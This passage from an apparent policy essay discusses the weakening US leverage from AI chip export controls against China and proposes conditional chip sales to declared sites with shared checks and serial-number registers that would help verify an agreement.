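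This leverage is also weaker than it used to be. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that China can respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia. Washington moved to stop this days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs will test the two countries' fragile détente. Once Washington has imposed restrictions, it can win concessions only by credibly offering to lift them, but Trump has said he would be content to sell China no chips at all.

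An offer might work better than a threat. The United States could sell China a fixed number of chips each year on condition that they go to declared sites and that both countries accept the same checks. Each sale would add chips to the register with serial numbers from a foreign factory, so the sales would also help to verify the agreement. This would work only if China wanted the chips, and its few orders for the H200 suggest that it may prefer to wait for its own.
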